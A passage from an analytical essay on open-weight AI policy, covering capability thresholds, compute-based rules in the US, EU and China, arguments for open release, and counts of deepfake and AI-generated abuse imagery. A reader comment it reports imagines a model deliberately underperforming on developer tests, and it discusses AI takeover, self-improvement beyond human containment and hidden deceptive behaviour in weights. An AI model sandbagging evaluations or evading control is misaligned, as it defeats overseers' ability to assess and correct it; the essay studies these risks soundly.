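This threshold is higher than one based on bioweapons would be because of his view of the benefits. An open model that helps amateurs make a virus is terrible for the virus's victims, but researchers can still use the model to learn how to control later systems. A model that speeds up AI research could help anyone with enough computers build those later systems sooner, before researchers have learned to control them. A model that can replicate on its own could also do damage without any malicious user, and nobody could withdraw it. At that level of capability, the risk of takeover becomes an argument against open release.

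Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments would be unlikely to want to release models this capable, and so campaigners need not spend much effort on preventing such releases. That guess looks less plausible now than in 2025, because Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which at its launch came close to the leading closed model.

### Objections in the replies

Some readers thought Greenblatt had overestimated the benefits. One pointed out that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large models, R1 and V3, and mostly worked with much smaller ones, including an 8-billion-weight model derived from R1. If that is right, developers could give researchers most of what they need by publishing small models, which become dangerous later than large ones and are cheaper to train without biological data. Someone replied that researchers did use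 a Llama model with 70 billion weights and would probably move to larger ones. The objection is serious because it suggests a way to keep most of the research benefit without the harm Greenblatt was willing to accept.

Another reader doubted that the deaths would occur, citing a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier asked for plots where terrorists do enormous damage with few resources. People sent in plenty of ideas, but real terrorists hardly ever attempt anything of the kind. Greenblatt agreed that potential bioterrorists are rare and that this lowers the risk, but he answered that his probabilities were low enough for a few slightly competent attempts to account for them.

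Other readers thought the estimate of the harm was too low. A pandemic might make governments worse at decisions just when they need to make good ones about AI. North Korea, which probably can't build a leading model, might be able to fine-tune one for weapons work. One commenter feared that a dangerous model would deliberately do badly in its developer's tests, and that the developer would release it in the belief that it was safe. This worry applies to every capability threshold, since a threshold protects people only if the tests accurately measure what the model can do.

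### Closed models as the more urgent danger

If speeding up AI research is the most dangerous ability, closed models will probably have it first. danielms (2026), who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues this in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, a November post on the forum LessWrong. danielms thinks the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until humans can no longer contain them. The post argues that the open-weight models of late 2026 aren't intelligent enough to start that process and can't work for long enough, and that small groups who download them lack the computing power for the experiments. It says the models that the leading companies use internally are far ahead, and that the gap is probably widening.

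danielms cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It estimated that month that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with research. METR did not measure exactly what Greenblatt's 1.5-fold threshold refers to, but its estimate suggests that the leading closed models are near it or past it. danielms therefore wants governments to stop frontier development, and points to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. A ban on open weights, in this view, is unnecessary and might be counterproductive.

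This is a good argument about which danger comes first, but it is less informative about what happens afterwards. *AI researchers and executives continue to underestimate the …* (2026) argues the opposite on the same forum. It says that even if companies like Anthropic learn to control their own systems, other people will be running open models 6 to 12 months behind, without most of those controls. The shortage of computing power is also a weaker obstacle for a large company or a government than for a small group.

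Anthropic has argued that openness hardly matters to one of its main concerns, that an authoritarian state could use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or carry out severe repression. Restricting open release would not stop such a state from training a model in secret and giving it only to its army, and Anthropic wrote that a model like this might be the most dangerous.

### How laws encode type and capability

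A law needs a measure of capability that officials can check, and American and European lawmakers both chose training compute. The American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs to the government, along with safety test results and how they protected the weights. It did not forbid publishing the weights. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the one for biological models was 10²³.

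Evo 2, the open DNA model, shows why the order's drafters needed a separate number. Its largest version has 40 billion weights and learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual approximation, its training took

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{10}) \times (9.3 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. This is about 22 times the biological threshold, but only about a forty-fifth of the general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the Arc Institute released the model.

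The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. Developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, although they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer may still publish the weights of such a model, but must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack.

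The Act has no separate threshold for biological models. These duties apply only to general-purpose models, so a model like Evo 2 probably falls outside them, however dangerous it might be. The executive order took account of both type and capability but required only reports, while the Act imposes more demanding requirements on fewer types of model.

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that had asked for public comment on open weights that February, reported that there was too little evidence to justify restricting them at that time. It had assessed their marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had recommended. The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act. This monitoring can inform decisions about future models, but for a model that is already public, it can only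 help the government identify what to defend against.

### Compute as a measure of ability

Any fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Even if progress had only continued at that pace, a level of ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have taken far fewer three years later:

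$$10^{26} \times 2^{-36/8} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{24}$$

This is less than half the European threshold. If a government had set its threshold at 10²⁶ because it feared a particular ability, some models with that ability would now fall below it.

Artificial Analysis gives Alibaba's two Qwen3.8 models almost the same score, but European law could easily presume systemic risk only for the flagship. The flagship uses 95 billion weights at a time and would cross the European threshold after about 17.5 trillion training tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its size. The smaller model uses 6 billion and would need about 280 trillion tokens.

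Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses about 104 billion weights at a time, would reach the old American threshold of 10²⁶ operations only after training on about 160 trillion tokens. A company training one of the most capable open-weight models could probably have stayed below it.

Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely, because a developer can calculate it before training and an official can check it without understanding the model. The AI Act partly uses it this way. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. Testing directly for dangerous abilities would be a better way to decide whether to release a model openly, but the developer can do this only after the model exists and has to trust the result.

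### Tiered release and mandatory testing

A single threshold can also mean that, of two models with nearly the same capability, one is released to everyone and the other to nobody outside the company. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) instead proposes tiered release, together with investment in technical safeguards and in society's preparedness. A developer might, for example, let auditors examine a model first, then admit vetted users, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turned up. This gives defenders time to prepare, but publishing the weights still cannot be undone. Someone must also decide which tier each model belongs in, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that each developer currently makes that decision itself, without shared standards.

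Compulsory safety tests would be one way to set a standard, but they could amount to a ban. In the summer of 2026, most of the largest technology companies backed an open letter against banning open-weight models. Anthropic, which sells closed models, replied that it had never advocated a ban, and that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) called this a de facto ban.

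Whether Iaso is right depends on what the test covers. Regulators should remove a model's refusals before testing it if they want to know what criminals could do with it. An open model with dangerous abilities would almost certainly fail such a test, while a closed model with the same abilities could still pass because its developer can filter requests and close accounts. This means mandatory testing could well act as a ban on openly releasing the most capable models, while for weaker ones it would only add the cost and delay of the tests.

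### Policy in the United States

The United States has no law that stops a developer from publishing weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the administration's reason, which was that the benefits of letting people publish weights "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it. In 2026 the Commerce Department briefly applied export controls to Fable 5, also a closed model, made by Anthropic. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the country had applied such controls to an AI model.

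The US government also has a reason to want more open models, because most of the capable ones are Chinese and, as Transformer notes, Washington considers advanced open-weight models strategically valuable. Hedlin complained in September 2026 that surprisingly little attention had gone to what to do about increasingly capable open models. He wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority, because he expects people to build on China's otherwise. If he is right, an American threshold would achieve little by itself, because users could download an equally capable Chinese model.

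### Policy in China

The Chinese government has moved closer to a tiered system than the American one, but has not settled the details. From June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce held private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* cautioned at the time that nobody had decided anything, and that the only written scheme was an unofficial proposal from a meeting of legal scholars.

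On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open*, 2026). Many observers took this as an endorsement of open weights. Webster pointed out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

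According to Webster, Chinese officials had tolerated open releases so far because open models attract attention, talent and investment to Chinese companies and undercut expensive American rivals. He added that open models suit companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. He thought that cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change the policy, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

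Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, saw a three-tier system emerging that August. Companies could freely publish models with basic capabilities. The most advanced would face a security review, and the most sensitive would stay inside China.

The draft export controls that followed on 16 October were milder for open models than that scheme suggested. They list 23 AI technologies, including some used in large language models and agents. A company would need permission to transfer a listed technology abroad or to deploy a model containing it on foreign servers. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get a simpler licence, while anything already public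 would be exempt. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of some technologies, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

The ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its reasons, and mentioned AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself. But the prohibition on models trained on sensitive data depends on what China would lose by exporting them, which may have little to do with how dangerous they are to everyone else. For example, a model could be excellent at attacking computers without containing any state secrets.

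In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS described the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models, but the first results were less dramatic. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, and six days later an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, during the public consultation on the draft, which closed on 15 November.

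## The case for open release of capable models

Some researchers and companies want developers to publish the weights of even the most capable models. Some fear what a few companies could do with sole control of such models, and others expect outsiders to find faults that a developer would miss. Some think that people who defend computer networks need models they can run and alter, or that a country that holds back will only let others take the lead. Rising capability strengthens some of these arguments and weakens others, and few of them apply equally to chatbots and image generators.

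### Concentration of power

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable general-purpose models. Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, compares such a model to a computer or a pen, and argues that nobody can guarantee a tool with so many uses will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and let people use only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

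The few people who still have the whole model then gain a large advantage. They can fine-tune it, study its internal calculations and use it to build a better one, while everyone else gets only what the service allows. Howard expects this advantage to grow, and expects anyone who wants money or power to go after the weights. Some would spend the roughly $100 million he thought it cost to train a leading model. Others would use bribery, blackmail or theft, or look for a job at one of the companies or on the licensing board. He thinks the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state, and that history shows such gaps in power lead to violence.

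Howard's argument gets stronger as AI improves. If progress stops at a modest level, he thinks licensing would be unnecessary but not very harmful. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would reserve it for a handful of companies. Seger and colleagues, writing the same year, thought developers should keep the most capable models closed.

Howard also says that controls are pointless because weights are easy to copy and steal, which seems to imply that no company could keep its monopoly for long. He answers that leaks would help people who ignore the law and leave everyone else with the restricted service. This is a reasonable reply, but publishing the weights doesn't distribute the hardware needed to run them. A company with a hundred times as many chips as its rivals can run a hundred times as many copies of the same public model. Open release prevents the company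 from denying others the model, but the company may still be far more powerful than they are.

The argument also depends on the model being general. A company with sole control of the best image generator might dominate the market for illustrations, but it would not rival a state. The sole owner of a biological design model could gain a large lead in drug research, a more serious but still limited kind of power.

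Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, focuses more on individuals in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, describing a dissident who plans a protest with an AI assistant. If she uses a closed model, the company can read her questions and a government can demand them, whereas a model on her own laptop keeps them private. Closed services also usually require a bank card, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the assistants that activists need. His argument therefore supports releasing capable models that fit on affordable computers much more than it supports releasing models that only a data centre can run.

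Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper against releasing highly capable models, called preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

### Openness at every stage of capability

In *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), Eiras, Petrov and colleagues divide AI development into three stages and support open release at all of them. In the near term, people experiment with existing technology. In the mid term, they adopt it widely and developers scale it up, so its abilities grow fairly predictably. The long term begins with a technical advance that makes AI dramatically more capable.

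For the first two stages, they list the positive and negative effects of openness on research, security, access and society at large. They count the freedom to build on a model as positive and the inability to roll back a release as negative. They conclude that the benefits are greater overall. But a list like this doesn't show how large each effect is, and one disaster could outweigh many modest benefits.

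Eiras and colleagues admit that the debate about the long term is highly speculative. They favor openness at that stage mainly because more researchers could work on making AI do what people intend, and because no single group would control the strongest system. Greenblatt gave a similar reason for tolerating some dangerous releases, but not releases of models that could significantly speed up AI research. Eiras and colleagues' long-term position is convincing only if openness helps safety research more than it helps people build still stronger systems, and nobody has shown that it does.

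### Outside scrutiny

People who favour open release often compare it with open-source software, where strangers find bugs that the original developers missed. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the July open letter against banning open-weight models, applies the comparison to safety. Its signers point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and argue that a broad community can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* predicts that an open ecosystem would find and patch security flaws faster than one that treats open models as threats. It adds that most supporters of open models have considered the advantages too obvious to spell out, which may be why the claim has so little measured evidence behind it.

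The comparison with software is only partly accurate. A programmer can read a program's source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and developers usually keep secret the training data that might explain a fault. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

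Scrutiny is most useful for faults that nobody intended. A general language model might have a hidden tendency to deceive its users, and researchers who have the weights are more likely to find it. Researchers could also learn which dangerous sequences a biological design model handles well, and Evo 2's published data and code make this easier. Scrutiny helps less with an image generator that undresses people, because its users want it to do that and no audit is needed to discover it.

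As models become more capable, their hidden faults matter more, but fewer outsiders have the hardware to study the largest ones. The US government could do more to find these faults. AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026) reports that the Trump administration told leading developers over the summer that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests. The decision pleased companies that feared more regulation, but it leaves the testing of open models to their developers and to volunteers.

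### Models for defenders

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that wide access to AI can help defenders more than attackers. He thinks defenders have the advantage because they are far more numerous, have more chips, and control the software, which they can check with AI before release. He also thinks skilled attackers have less to gain, since they can already break into any organisation they choose.

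A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose a program has N flaws, the maker finds and repairs a share q of them in time, and attackers find a share a of the rest. The number of flaws that attackers can exploit is

$$F = N(1-q)a$$

Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Its maker repairs half, and attackers find a tenth of the rest, which is five. A new model then raises the attackers' share to 40 percent. If the maker uses the model to repair 90 percent of the flaws, attackers find only four, and the program is safer than before. If the maker repairs only 80 percent, attackers find eight. Saxe accepts that the outcome depends on who adopts the new tools, how they use them, and how fast. Two people with the same model will tend to find the same flaws, and the maker can look first, which supports his case. But a hospital that never installs the repaired version is still exposed.

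Most of this argument supports access to closed models at least as much as access to open ones. Saxe wants closed developers to give defenders their best cybersecurity tools, because attackers tend to avoid services where staff will notice and block them. He concedes that attackers can alter an open-weight model until it is more useful to them than a closed one. He still favors releasing the weights of American models, mainly because democracies may otherwise come to depend on Chinese ones.

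Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, gives a more direct reason for defenders to have open weights. He cites Hugging Face, which used an open Chinese model to analyse an attack on its own systems after closed models refused to help. Closed developers could partly solve this problem by checking who their customers are, and Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected security firms access to advanced cybersecurity models (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). But the developer chooses those firms, and a victim may not want to send stolen passwords and private logs to another company. A victim that runs an open model itself doesn't need the developer's approval and can keep that data on its own systems.

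The argument from defence is much weaker for most narrow models. A model that generates intimate images gives the people in the pictures no way to protect themselves. A social media platform could train a detector on the model's output, but that would only help it remove pictures that someone had already made. A bank could use a voice cloner to test its voice checks, but the cloner wouldn't help someone who gets a call in a relative's copied voice.

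In biology, defenders could use a model to study a new virus or design a vaccine, but they might be too slow. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. If small DNA printers turned out to be dangerous, Howard would secure those machines rather than restrict the world's computers. He admits this would be a big job, though a smaller one than restricting computers. Securing the printers would be sensible, but it would also work if every capable model were closed.

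### Restraint by one country

Saxe writes that trying to stop capabilities from spreading "just clearly won't work", because the United States and China would have to cooperate more closely than they have on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. Hedlin doubts that American companies could compete with Chinese open models if they offered only closed ones, which often cost more. He thinks the United States could make the world's open models safer, since it has a strong community of safety researchers and an estimated 75 percent of global computing capacity. It could develop ways to remove dangerous abilities from open models and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

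Hedlin also thinks American open models would help negotiations with China. If the United States proposed safety rules for open weights but had no open model capable enough to fall under them, China might see the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and to pay only on delivery.

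Saxe worries that Chinese models will run commands on the servers of democratic countries. He considers this a much greater risk than the help that American open weights would give attackers, but he estimates neither risk. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own machines doesn't give the Chinese government control of those machines, so the danger would have to come from behaviour hidden in the weights. If outside scrutiny were as effective as the open letter suggests, researchers would have a good chance of finding that behaviour. Anyone who uses both arguments has to explain why scrutiny would make American models safe but not Chinese ones.

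Even if restraint by one country is futile, that justifies releasing only models about as capable as those already public. Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If an American company published the weights of a leading closed model, attackers would have its abilities about four months earlier. Two developers might also each justify a release by pointing to the other's.

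Withholding a model looks most futile for image generators, because good ones are already public and a small company can train another. It looks less futile for the largest language models, which only a few companies can afford to build. If the Chinese government stopped Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI from publishing their best models, the supply of large open models would shrink a great deal. If governments cooperate, then, the futility argument is weaker for the most capable models, which could do the most harm.

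The United States and China might cooperate on open-weight models. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) describes coordination as technically feasible even with little trust, but warns that each side may be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on the threat of biological weapons because it is at risk too. Uren suspected in July 2026 that both governments would soon restrict open models for their own reasons. The draft export rules that China published in October were milder than he expected, but they show that a country's willingness to release models openly can change.

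### Whether supporters name a level at which to stop

Howard, Saxe and Ng don't name a level of capability at which they would stop releasing weights. The signers of the open letter object to "premature restrictions", which suggests that some restriction might one day be justified, but they don't say when. Eiras and colleagues explicitly support open release in the long term too. They and Howard fear a monopoly most when the technology is most powerful, which leaves little room for a threshold.

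Saxe's position would be easier to overturn with evidence, because it assumes that defenders can adopt AI faster than attackers. He wrote on 1 July that no catastrophe had occurred. Proof that attackers were gaining more would undermine his case, even though he sets no limit in advance. Ng accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed directions for harming others, but anyone with the weights can remove those refusals. He puts more trust in responsible use, and compares a model to a hammer, whose safety depends on the person using it.

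Hedlin comes closest to setting a condition on open release, since he would pay only for models that meet safety standards. A developer whose model failed to meet them would not be paid but could still publish the weights.

Most of these writers prefer to regulate how people use AI. Howard supports liability for misuse and would make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Eiras and colleagues would not hold developers liable for other people's misuse unless the developers had built the model to encourage it. Such rules can deter a company with a reputation to protect, but they do little against an anonymous attacker. Howard also warns that bad regulation may be impossible to undo. That is a good reason for caution, but an open release is harder to reverse, since a legislature can repeal a law and a developer cannot recall a model.

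### Commercial interests

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and open models limit what they can charge. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that open models can do this without taking much of the market. Uren cites a source, whom Axios describes as close to the Trump administration, who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open models every three to five months. Amodei denies wanting such a ban. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies but do nothing about criminals.

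Nvidia makes the chips that most AI companies use, so it gains when more organisations run models themselves. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the site for about $12.9 billion, and said that Nvidia already contributed more open models and data to it than anyone else. According to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a senior figure at a leading AI company told the Financial Times that Huang wants models to become cheap and interchangeable so that Nvidia keeps the best position in the industry. Huang co-wrote the open letter, whose first signers also included Microsoft, which rents out computing power; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX.

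By early August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI were among them, which Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes as leaving Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on. Their signatures may not show that the case for openness persuades even companies it could hurt. Both signed only after their absence had become the focus of coverage, as Masnick (2026) notes, and signing did not oblige either company to publish its best model.

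Some companies have an interest in both open and closed models. In October 2026 Meta introduced Muse Wonder, a closed model, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two desktop Macs. Patience thinks the free model will be good enough for many of the customers Meta needs for the closed one.

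## Open image, video and voice generators

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor opposed limits on open release, but accepted that open image and voice generators add significant risk compared with closed ones. There is now much more evidence about images, and it complicates their claim, because around January 2026 a closed service produced millions of sexualised images. The claim still holds for images and video if the closed model has working safeguards, but it remains largely untested for voices.

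### Why these models need little general ability to do harm

Someone who uses an image generator to make and share a sexual picture of a real person almost always succeeds in causing harm, because the picture does harm as soon as it is shared. It can humiliate a student even if her classmates don't believe it is real. A language model, by contrast, usually does only part of the work of a crime, and many attempts fail.

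The generator therefore only has to depict a recognisable person convincingly. It doesn't need to plan, reason or use tools, and it may be useless for anything else. Capability matters mainly until the output looks real, and still images reached that point first. In 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection charity Thorn predicted in *Generative ML and CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) that generated images indistinguishable from photographs would probably be common very soon. Realistic video became common only in 2025.

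Many of these models fit on a gaming computer, so their users also do not need a data centre or a hosting company that might notice what they are making.

People can also customise a generator cheaply and pass the result on. Most use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and d columns, the customised model uses

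$$W' = W + BA$$

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 3,000 and r = 16, W contains 9 million numbers, while B and A together contain 96,000, or about 1 percent as many. An illustrator can train an add-on that imitates her own style and send it to a colleague as a small file. Someone else can just as easily train and share one that imitates a particular woman's face and body.

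An add-on works only with the weights of the model it modifies, so the add-ons that strangers trade are almost always for models whose weights somebody has published. A closed developer can offer customisation on its own servers, where it can inspect the training pictures and refuse requests.

### Downloadable models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted the publicly downloadable generators customised to depict real people. All three worked at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Hawkins also worked for Google DeepMind, which makes closed image generators.

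Researchers collected every model on the sharing site CivitAI that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". Nearly all of these models generated photorealistic pictures of a named person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of them, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024. A few people uploaded many of the models. One account shared 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

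Of the hundred most popular models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Most of the women were actors or musicians. But those hundred models accounted for slightly less than a tenth of all downloads, so most of the demand was for the other 34,000 or so. More than 1,000 models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

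The researchers took 15,349 customised versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, an earlier member of the FLUX family, from CivitAI and Hugging Face, leaving out those that hardly anyone used. They labelled each one by hand from its name and description, and judged that 2,083 were meant to depict real people. These made up 29 percent of the Flux versions and 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion versions. Of the 2,083, 96 percent depicted women and all but 197 were on CivitAI.

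A new open image generator may add to the danger even when others are already public. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month the open image generator Flux came out, and by December 44 percent of the Flux add-ons on CivitAI targeted real people. Capable open generators had already been available for two years when Flux was released, and if they had met the demand, a better one should have made little difference. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the increase, and some creators may simply have switched from an older model.

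These models depend directly on open weights, because their creators needed a base model to alter, but their link to harm is less direct. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and a model's description doesn't show what its users made with it. One download may lead to thousands of abusive pictures or to none. Creators tagged 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2 percent "nude", but CivitAI banned sexual pictures of real people, so creators had a motive to leave such tags out. The study also covers only public sites, so it misses whatever people make for themselves or trade in private.

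### Images of child sexual abuse

Private trading matters most for child abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues found no models meant to make photorealistic pictures of children, because people who want such models use more restricted channels.

The 2023 report from Stanford and Thorn, the one study that Kapoor and colleagues graded as complete, had traced most of the generated images in such channels to Stable Diffusion. That December, Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* finding more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse in a large dataset used to train generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images may have helped the model learn to produce similar ones, although their presence in the data doesn't prove it.

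Thiel could discover this because the dataset was public. Outsiders can't check a closed developer's training data in the same way. But the discovery could not reverse the release. About a year later, Hawkins and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

More recent counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts find abuse material and get it removed. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* lists 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos for 2025. The total was only about 14 percent higher than in 2024, but the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to 4,600.

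Still images then increased again. The analysts confirmed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). That is 40 percent more than the 4,512 reported for all of 2025 in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). However, 2025 was a low year for still images. The total for the first half of 2026 is about 90 percent of the total for all of 2024, which is still rapid growth but less dramatic than the 40 percent figure.

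AI-generated material is still a small share of reported abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation handled 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). Only 491 of them, or about one in 635, contained realistic AI-generated material. But the AI videos were more often extreme. The charity's analysts put 65 percent of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026).

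The totals partly reflect where analysts look and what the public reports to them. They also don't measure how many children are affected, because one person may generate many pictures of the same child, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes.

The counts also don't separate open models from closed ones. The analysts saw offenders take up several open video generators as soon as they came out in 2025. Based on such observations, the charity thinks the wider choice of open models may have contributed to the rise, but it hasn't measured the effect. The clearest link to open weights is a dark-web forum where the analysts found 202 customised models in December 2025, some of which imitated identified victims of abuse. Customised models like these need a base model that the user can run. The finding fits Casper and colleagues' judgement that altered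 open-weight models are the most common tools for making this material, but it doesn't show how many of the 8,029 images and videos came from them.

### Sexualised images from closed services

Grok is an AI assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on the social network X. Nobody outside the company could download the image generator it used in January 2026. In the last days of December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of other people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results in public replies, where the people pictured and everyone they knew could see them.

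The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. From the sample it estimated that about 3 million of the images were sexualised, or about 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It counted images of people in swimwear as sexualised, as well as explicit poses. It didn't look at users' requests, so it couldn't tell how many images were altered photographs of real people and how many showed imaginary people. The number of victims was therefore probably well below 3 million.

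On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later it said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters could still get sexualised pictures from Grok in February, even after telling it that the people in them had not consented. Microsoft had responded much faster to the Taylor Swift pictures in 2024. Both companies had complete control over their models, so their responses differed because of how they used that control.

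No comparable count exists for open generators, because people run them at home, so it is impossible to say whether open or closed generators have produced more sexualised pictures of real people in total. If users of open generators made 100,000 a month, a figure invented for comparison, they would take two and a half years to match the number Grok produced in eleven days. At 3 million a month, they would take one month.

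Closed services other than Grok are also involved. In 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found companion chatbots that offered sexual conversations with simulated children and could also generate criminal images. Members of the public had found these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. Apps that "undress" people in photographs had also begun to produce sexual videos.

A small company can build an app like this on an open-weight model without its customers knowing. Some of the harm done through closed services may therefore depend on open weights.

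### Openness, safeguards and ease of use

Grok's users needed no special hardware or customised model, and no skill beyond writing a short request, and X gave them an audience. A service with closed weights can evidently cause harm on a very large scale if it is easy to use and its safeguards are weak.

Open weights let a committed offender produce material that nearly every legitimate service refuses to make, and adapt a model to a particular victim. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts describe some offenders as using powerful hardware and methods that take months to master. Few people will go to that trouble, but those who do can make extreme and convincing material. *Harm without limits* adds that a single application can now produce abusive images with minimal effort, so less determined offenders may also gain access to such tools.

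An invented example shows how these factors combine. Suppose 10,000 people would misuse a picture service that anyone can open in a browser, and its filters stop 95 percent of them. The other 500 succeed. If the developer publishes the weights instead, suppose only 2,000 people have the hardware and patience to misuse the model, but nothing stops them. The open release then has 1,500 more successful misusers than the service. If the filters stop only half the people who try, 5,000 succeed through the service, and the open release has 3,000 fewer. With n_c people trying to misuse the closed service and n_o able to misuse the open model, the open release is worse when the share b that the filters block satisfies

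$$b > 1 - \frac{n_o}{n_c}$$

which in this example means more than 80 percent.

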